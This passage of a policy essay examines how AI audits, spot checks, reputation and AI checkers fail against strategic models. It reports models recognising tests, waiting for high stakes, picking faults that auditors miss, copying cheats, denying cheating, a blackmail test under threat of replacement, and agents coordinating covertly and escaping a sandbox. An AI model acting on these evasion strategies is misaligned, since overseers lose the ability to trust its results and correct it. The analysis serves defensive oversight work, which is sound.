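In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which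 Gyges counts as a form of payment. Gyges also argues that some donations to METR can be traced to investors in Anthropic.

METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But in two reviews about Claude Opus 4.6 and two about the July models, it accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time. These four agreements could mean that the risk really was low, or that METR was willing to criticise a friend's reasoning but reluctant to reject the result. In Gujarat, the researchers could tell honest auditors from dishonest ones only because they had sent somebody else to measure the same chimneys.

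Gyges's objection about numbers is weaker when an evaluator can sample at random. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, but the sample size needed for a reliable estimate hardly depends on how much there is to sample. Six evaluators could learn a lot about how often Anthropic's monitoring misses a planted violation, for example. However, METR's interviews and document reviews were not random samples, and a small team may never hear about something important.

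### Talking to an evaluator

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them what to look for, which is one reason a dispute at OpenAI matters to auditing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

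The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public doesn't have the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company has good reason to control who shares its secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But whichever account is right, employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired are safest telling an evaluator very little. A company could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with the evaluator in advance what staff may discuss, and by letting staff speak to the evaluator without a manager present. Brundage and colleagues recommend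 legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, as long as auditors follow established practices.

### Licensed private verifiers

A government could give auditors more authority without doing all the work itself. Bodkin and colleagues, who include Gillian Hadfield, describe a proposal she made with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would license private regulators and require AI developers to have one of them verify their compliance. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking. The government would need enough expertise to set the goals and judge the regulators, but not to inspect every model.

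Fathom's *The Missing Layer* argues for such bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations. Fathom campaigns for them, and reports that bills to establish them have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that buyers have no standard way to vet an AI evaluator and no shared definition of independence. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, said in another interview that outside audits of every use of AI would be unworkable, but that they are becoming almost standard for high-risk decisions.

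Licensing would help with the first of these problems. But if developers choose and pay their verifier, competition could favour the most lenient, as it seems to have done among rating agencies. The government would have to revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but it may struggle to identify them. Suppose a typical developer has a serious accident once every 1,000 years, and a lax verifier doubles that rate among its clients. A lax verifier with ten clients would still go 50 years, on average, before an accident drew attention to it. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the verifier's checks instead of waiting for accidents.

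Another objection is to rewarding certified developers with protection from liability. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, originally proposed giving them a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also reduce the money they have at stake, so a mistaken certificate would do more harm than no certificate. A safer rule might require certification and leave liability unchanged.

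### Auditors by the end of December

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies made voluntary promises to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

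The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they know which standards the audits will use. They will also choose the auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has reason to interpret a new standard leniently. The government could reduce this problem by having the companies pay into a common fund, assigning auditors at random, and having a second team repeat part of each audit.

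Random assignment needs several auditors who could each do the job well, and there may be too few. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that one organisation can work across companies. In a four-week pilot, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the later study of a single question at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of staff time. At that rate, ten such questions at each of six companies would take more than 1,600 weeks of work, or over 30 people for a year. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. If a new evaluator has to train people for a year before they can do this work alone, most of the people available during that year will be those already doing it.

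## What fails when the AI itself acts strategically

Spot audits, reputation, bonds and intermediaries share four assumptions:

- The audited party cannot tell when somebody is checking.
- Its faults eventually come to light.
- Penalties matter to whoever decides how it behaves.
- The checker is independent of it.

People and firms often violate one or two of these. A strategic AI, meaning one that behaves as if it chooses its actions based on when and how people will check it, could violate all four.

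Calling an AI's behaviour strategic implies nothing about whether the AI is conscious. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Engineers designed that software to do this, but an AI system could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

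### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues analyse a company that has built an AI coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if the assistant writes secure code in all of them, releases it for 10,000 real uses. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means it prefers to write insecure code once released.

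Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it thinks is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant would always write secure code. If a misaligned one writes insecure code at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant always recognises a test, it can write secure code in all 1,000. The odds then stay even, and the company has learned nothing about what the assistant will do after release.

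The company could try to make its tests indistinguishable from real uses. The assistant then has to write insecure code at the same rate p in both. It passes with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ and, if released, writes 10,000p insecure programs on average. If it gains nothing from writing secure code, its best choice is a p of 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, writes about ten insecure programs. With 10,000 tests, its best choice of p would still give it a 37% chance of passing, but it would then write only about one insecure program.

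In a more realistic case, the assistant usually can't tell tests from real use but sometimes sees something that could only occur in real use. Suppose this happens in 1% of real uses and the assistant can never identify a test. Its best policy is to behave well until it sees such a sign. It then passes every test and writes about 100 insecure programs in real use, and adding tests makes no difference. With 1,000 tests, this policy is best as long as the assistant can recognise more than about one real use in 1,000.

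| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Insecure programs if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time at random | 0.004% | Below 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from real uses | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Is certain about 1% of real uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

If tests are what the assistant can recognise, the company is better off. When the assistant sees no sign of a test, it may conclude that it is probably in real use and misbehave, so any test that gives no sign can catch it.

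### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

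These scores measure how well models can tell tests from real uses when asked, but a model may not consider the question unprompted. The real sessions also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's usual traffic. In the testing game, a model's average score matters less than the few cases in which it is certain. A model that mistook 1% of the tests for real uses, and misbehaved in those, would almost certainly fail. But a model could be unsure about nearly everything and still pass if it misbehaved only in the few real uses it was certain about.

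Counting how often models mention a test can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied on unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had declined. When models comment often, an evaluator may be unable to reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

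A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes robot control, found no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% when it did not. But in one episode a model suspected a test, considered that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to pour the substance, and poured it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour in response.

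Models may behave worse in a test than in deployment because they think nothing real is at stake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models it tested considered, in most of their runs, whether the internet services they were using were simulated. A model that attacks a website it believes is fake might leave a real one alone, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

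### More realistic tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment can look artificial, and developers can make it more realistic. The task can also seem suspicious, because many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that people do not yet give to AI. A model suddenly put in charge of a power station could reasonably suspect a test even if the control room looked convincing.

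In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to avoid artificial environments by using real conversations. They took conversations users had held with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

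The method also made some large errors. For a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The method cannot cover situations that no user has yet brought to the earlier model.

If auditors sample the AI's real work after it is done, the AI has no test to recognise while working. Spot audits of deployed work are therefore harder for a strategic AI to game than tests before release, although they come too late to prevent irreversible harm. The AI may also learn how often audits happen, which is safe only if they are frequent enough to deter it from misbehaving.

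### Faults chosen because nobody will find them

Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to their testing game, called "pretend", in which the AI does whatever best serves its own aims without any risk of detection. A misaligned AI would always prefer this to honest work, and the company would see the same results either way.

A detection rate measured on honest mistakes can overstate how well reviewers would catch deliberate faults. Suppose there are ten kinds of fault, and reviewers find two thirds of the faults of each of nine kinds but none of the tenth. If honest mistakes are spread evenly over all ten kinds, reviewers find 60% of them. A strategic AI would produce only the tenth kind, so reviewers would find none of its faults, and neither audits nor bonds would deter it. To estimate the detection rate for deliberate faults, a company could ask a separate team to plant the hardest-to-find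 faults it can devise, instead of using typical past mistakes.

Even a detected fault may look like an honest mistake. If an honest coding assistant makes ten serious mistakes in every 1,000 programs, and a misaligned one makes the same number plus one deliberate fault, their fault rates are 1.0% and 1.1%. A company that knew the honest assistant's rate exactly would still have to check about 40,000 programs to have an even chance of noticing the difference. Investigating how each fault arose would require fewer checks, but each one would take longer.

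Waiting for results is no better protection if the AI delays its bad behaviour until after it has been judged. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them months later, after a software update, so a customer who judged the printer by its first weeks would have missed the problem.

### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

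A strategic AI can avoid being caught without knowing which of its actions are checked, as long as it can tell when the stakes are low and behaves well then. Suppose a company reviews an AI agent's first 600 payments, none above $1,000, and finds them all correct. An honest agent would produce this record, but so would one that was waiting for larger sums before cheating. The reviews are good evidence that the agent is competent, but they don't show whether it is honest.

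An AI with a good record is usually checked less, so the danger grows as people trust it more. If the company now allows payments of up to $100,000 and audits 5% of them, the agent can gain as much as $100,000 from one stolen payment. Under the deterrence condition for spot audits, an agent caught stealing that much would have to lose at least $1.9 million on top of the payment, even if audits always detected theft. Utah's prescribing pilot also moves from full approval to a weekly sample, but its list of permitted treatments stays short, so a good record does not give the AI access to more dangerous drugs.

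A company can base its checks on what could go wrong, whatever the agent's record. If 2% of payments exceed $10,000 and a person must approve each of those, the company checks 20 payments in every 1,000 and limits the loss from any single unapproved payment to $10,000. The agent could still steal many small amounts, but a random audit is more likely to catch repeated thefts than a single one, and the company could also cap the daily total.

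Waiting is also risky for the AI. If there is a 10% chance each month that the company will replace the model, it has only a 28% chance of still being in service after a year. Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting less rewarding, although a model close to replacement has little to lose by acting now.

### Who feels the penalty

Fines, forfeited bonds and lost customers hurt the firm that deploys the AI. They affect the AI itself only if the firm responds, for example by retraining it, restricting what it can do, or shutting it down.

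Penalties on the deployer are still worthwhile because the deployer chooses the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, suggests that this choice makes a large difference. Gray Swan tested how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file another team was using.

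| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A firm facing a large fine could switch from the last of these models to the first and cut the measured cheating rate by nearly 99%, whether or not either model responds to penalties. Small differences are less informative, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so models are less likely to have seen them in training, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

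Training can change a model's behaviour directly, but it can only penalise misconduct that somebody detects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Penalising cheating can therefore make it harder for later audits to detect.

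Threatening a model with failure in its instructions can reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, comparing ordinary instructions with stricter prompts that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the stricter prompts. The reduction doesn't show that models wanted to avoid failure, since the list of forbidden behaviour may simply have made the task clearer.

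The threat of shutdown, the most severe penalty available, could encourage concealment. Kovařík and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 believed another model was about to replace it and, in 84% of runs, threatened to reveal somebody's affair. The scenario was artificial, but the result is a reason to doubt that stronger threats always produce more honesty.

### Giving an AI something to lose

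Some legal scholars would give AI systems assets of their own. Arbel and colleagues propose A-corps, companies owned by people and run by AI, which would hold money that a court could take. Two of those colleagues, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI that could earn money through honest trade would then have something to lose by attacking people, and a court could make people keep their side of a bargain.

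The testing game shows when a small payment might be enough. Suppose the coding assistant gains one unit from each insecure program and receives a payment worth u units for each secure one, but only while it remains in service. If it misbehaves in a tiny share of cases, it gains that share of 10,000 units. With 1,000 indistinguishable tests, its chance of losing all future payments is about 1,000 times that share, so misbehaving stops being worthwhile once u reaches about 0.001. If the assistant always recognises tests, it runs no such risk, and u must be at least 1 to deter it.

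A payment is therefore cheap if it supplements good tests but expensive if it has to replace them. There are also several reasons to doubt that it would work.

- The AI's behaviour has to respond to the money. A company can ask a model what it wants, but a strategic model may not answer honestly, and further training may change the answer.
- The AI has to believe the offer. Developers regularly put models in invented situations, so an offer of payment could look like one more test. Enforceable rights would help only if the model could tell that they were real.
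- The amount at stake may be too small. An AI with $1 million in an account has the same problem as a judgment-proof firm if it could steal $100 million.
- Money is useful for causing harm as well as for rewarding good behaviour. A limit on what the AI could buy would reduce the danger, but also the value of the payment.
- Human owners might use an AI's separate assets to avoid paying for harm themselves. A law could prevent this by keeping the owners liable for whatever the AI could not pay.

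The first two doubts are the most serious because they concern whether the incentive exists at all. Until someone can measure how a model responds to money it could actually keep, it would be safer to make the deployer pay, without relying on this to influence the AI.

### A thousand copies, one policy

A company may run thousands of copies of one model. If the copies share a policy, meaning they act alike in similar situations, thousands of checks that find no problems can provide very little evidence.

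Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each complete one task a day and a person checks 50 of the results. If each copy independently misbehaves 1% of the time, the checks will find a problem on about 39% of days. Suppose instead that all the copies behave well on 99% of days and all misbehave on the rest, perhaps in response to some event they can all observe. The average rate is still 1%, but there is a 37% chance that nothing goes wrong for 100 days. The person would then have 5,000 clean checks. If failures were independent, that would support a failure rate below 0.06%.

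Shared errors made several AI checkers less useful in the same way, but a shared policy also has an advantage. On the day the copies misbehave, the first check reveals it, and the company can stop all 1,000. Catching one copy is strong evidence about every copy in a similar situation, which is not true of catching one dishonest employee.

A company can make deterrence much stronger by withdrawing every copy of a model after one proven case of misconduct. If all 1,000 copies misbehave once and auditors check 1% of the work, the chance of catching at least one is more than 99.99%, so misconduct is very risky for a model that depends on staying in service. Withdrawing a model over an honest mistake would be expensive, so the company should first establish that the misconduct was deliberate.

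### When agents copy one another's cheating

Copies do not always act alike, since each responds to its own instructions and surroundings. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents in total, on how other agents' conduct affects whether an agent cheats. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The rules forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

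Most of the experiments used a model called gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An evaluator who had tested only agents working alone would have badly underestimated how often the model would cheat in a team.

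Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheat had been penalized, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Public punishment is meant to deter others, but the record also showed them how to make the faulty test pass. Removing rejected work from the record might help, though Vaid did not test this.

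The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, and 82% if the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An auditor who finds a cheat should therefore check the agents that could have seen it next, because most agents in a random sample could not have.

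Cheating did not always spread. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

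### Checkers that side with the producer

An AI checker could miss a fault because it shares the producer's blind spots, or it could recognise the fault and approve the work anyway. The second case is collusion, and the two systems might not need to communicate to do it if they were copies with the same policy. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their work on jointly training a solver and an auditor, and note that regulators sometimes collude with the firms they supervise.

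Developers often assume that agents are isolated from one another, but in July 2026 that assumption failed. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they were not supposed to use, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some of OpenAI's agents also escaped the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that intending to keep agents separate is not enough to stop them from coordinating, although all the agents involved were producers, not checkers.

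An older idea from the economics of law enforcement, which Agarwal and colleagues also discuss, is to reward enforcers enough that they don't benefit from colluding. For an AI checker, this would mean rewarding it during training for every confirmed fault it finds. Similar rewards helped with ordinary mistakes in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, but the experiment did not test a pair of debaters that gained more by cooperating.

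People can also recheck a random sample of approved work, as Agarwal and colleagues propose. This catches only the faults they notice, so it works better for a program with a clear specification than for a strategy memo.

### Learned cheating or planned deception?

A model that learned reward hacking in training may have no aim beyond the current task. Planned deception requires the AI to pursue a later goal and adjust its behavior to what its overseers know. An agent that handles 600 payments honestly so that it can steal the next one would be planning in this sense.

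Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns reward hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability tests. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials look more like deception than the cheating does, but a model might also deny cheating because training favoured answers that people like to hear.

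Sceptics can point out that much of this cheating was easy to see. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which suggests that the agents made little effort to hide them. More deliberate misconduct often appears in scenarios designed to provoke it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. If the agents could not tell that they were being tested, this result is good evidence that they seldom sabotage ordinary work.

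Kovařík and colleagues consider the view that researchers should wait for stronger evidence before worrying about strategic AI. They reply that successful deception might go unnoticed and that solutions may take years to develop. The first point is fair, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that hidden deception is happening, because honest models would also leave none. The sceptics are probably right that current systems mostly show learned cheating. But that reassurance, like METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models, may not extend to more capable systems.

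An AI's learned behaviour can defeat an audit without the AI planning it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to prevent fast reproduction but measured it only in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly at all other times. Training could similarly select for AI behaviour that changes during tests. Models that learn to cheat in training may also go on to more serious misconduct. Faisal reports that this happened in research Anthropic published in August 2026.

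Researchers could test whether a model cheats strategically by giving it identical tasks and changing only whether it expects a review. If it cheats equally often either way, the obvious remedy is better tests and training rewards. If it cheats only when it expects no review, its clean test results are poor evidence of how it behaves unreviewed, and an organisation using it should have people approve any irreversible action in advance.

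An opposite objection is that a superintelligent AI would recognise every test, so work on better testing creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for this is far from conclusive. AI can both help people create more realistic tests and help models recognise them, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster.

The remedies in the table reduce the dependence on each assumption but do not remove it.

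| Institution | Assumption | Failure with a strategic AI | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The AI cannot recognise a test | It behaves well only in tests | Replay real situations and audit real work after release |
| Spot audits | Auditors can find the faults that matter | It chooses faults that auditors miss | Measure detection with deliberately difficult planted faults |
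| Reputation | Good conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes | It waits until the stakes rise | Base checks on possible harm, whatever the AI's record |
| Bonds and insurance | Whoever loses the money controls the conduct | The AI does not respond to its deployer's losses | Make the deployer liable and withdraw a model after proven misconduct |
| Intermediaries | The evaluator sees the same conduct as users | One mistaken verdict misleads everyone who relies on it | Give evaluators records of real use and test agents in groups |
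| AI checkers | The checker is independent of the producer | The checker approves faults it has recognised | Have people recheck a random sample of approved work |
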